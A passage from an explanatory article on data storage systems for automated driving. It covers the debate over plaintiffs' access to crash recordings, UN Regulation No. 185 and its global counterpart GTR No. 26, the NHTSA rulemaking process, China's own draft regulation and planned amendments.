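The argument is fairly strong for internal analyses, because engineers may write less frankly about a defect if their words could be used against the company. It is much weaker for the crash recording, because the injured person usually has no other record of what the vehicle detected. The Key Largo plaintiffs got the recording only after more than five years.

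### Other countries and later revisions

The parallel rule, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is intended for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking government approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters also included the 14 seconds of mandatory images in this version. The Alliance supported its adoption but stressed that NHTSA would have to complete its normal rulemaking process, including public comment, before any of it became binding in the United States. The entry into force of No. 185 will therefore not, by itself, require a robotaxi in San Francisco to have a DSSAD.

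China is writing its own regulation. In January 2026, its delegate told the UN working party that the regulation was based on the draft global rule, with additional and more detailed provisions. If those provisions require different data or intervals, a manufacturer that sells both in China and elsewhere may have to design its recorder to meet two sets of rules.

The UN requirements may change too. The group that drafted No. 185 listed the DSSAD among existing provisions that need amendment or improvement, and the working party has requested a three-year extension of the group's mandate.
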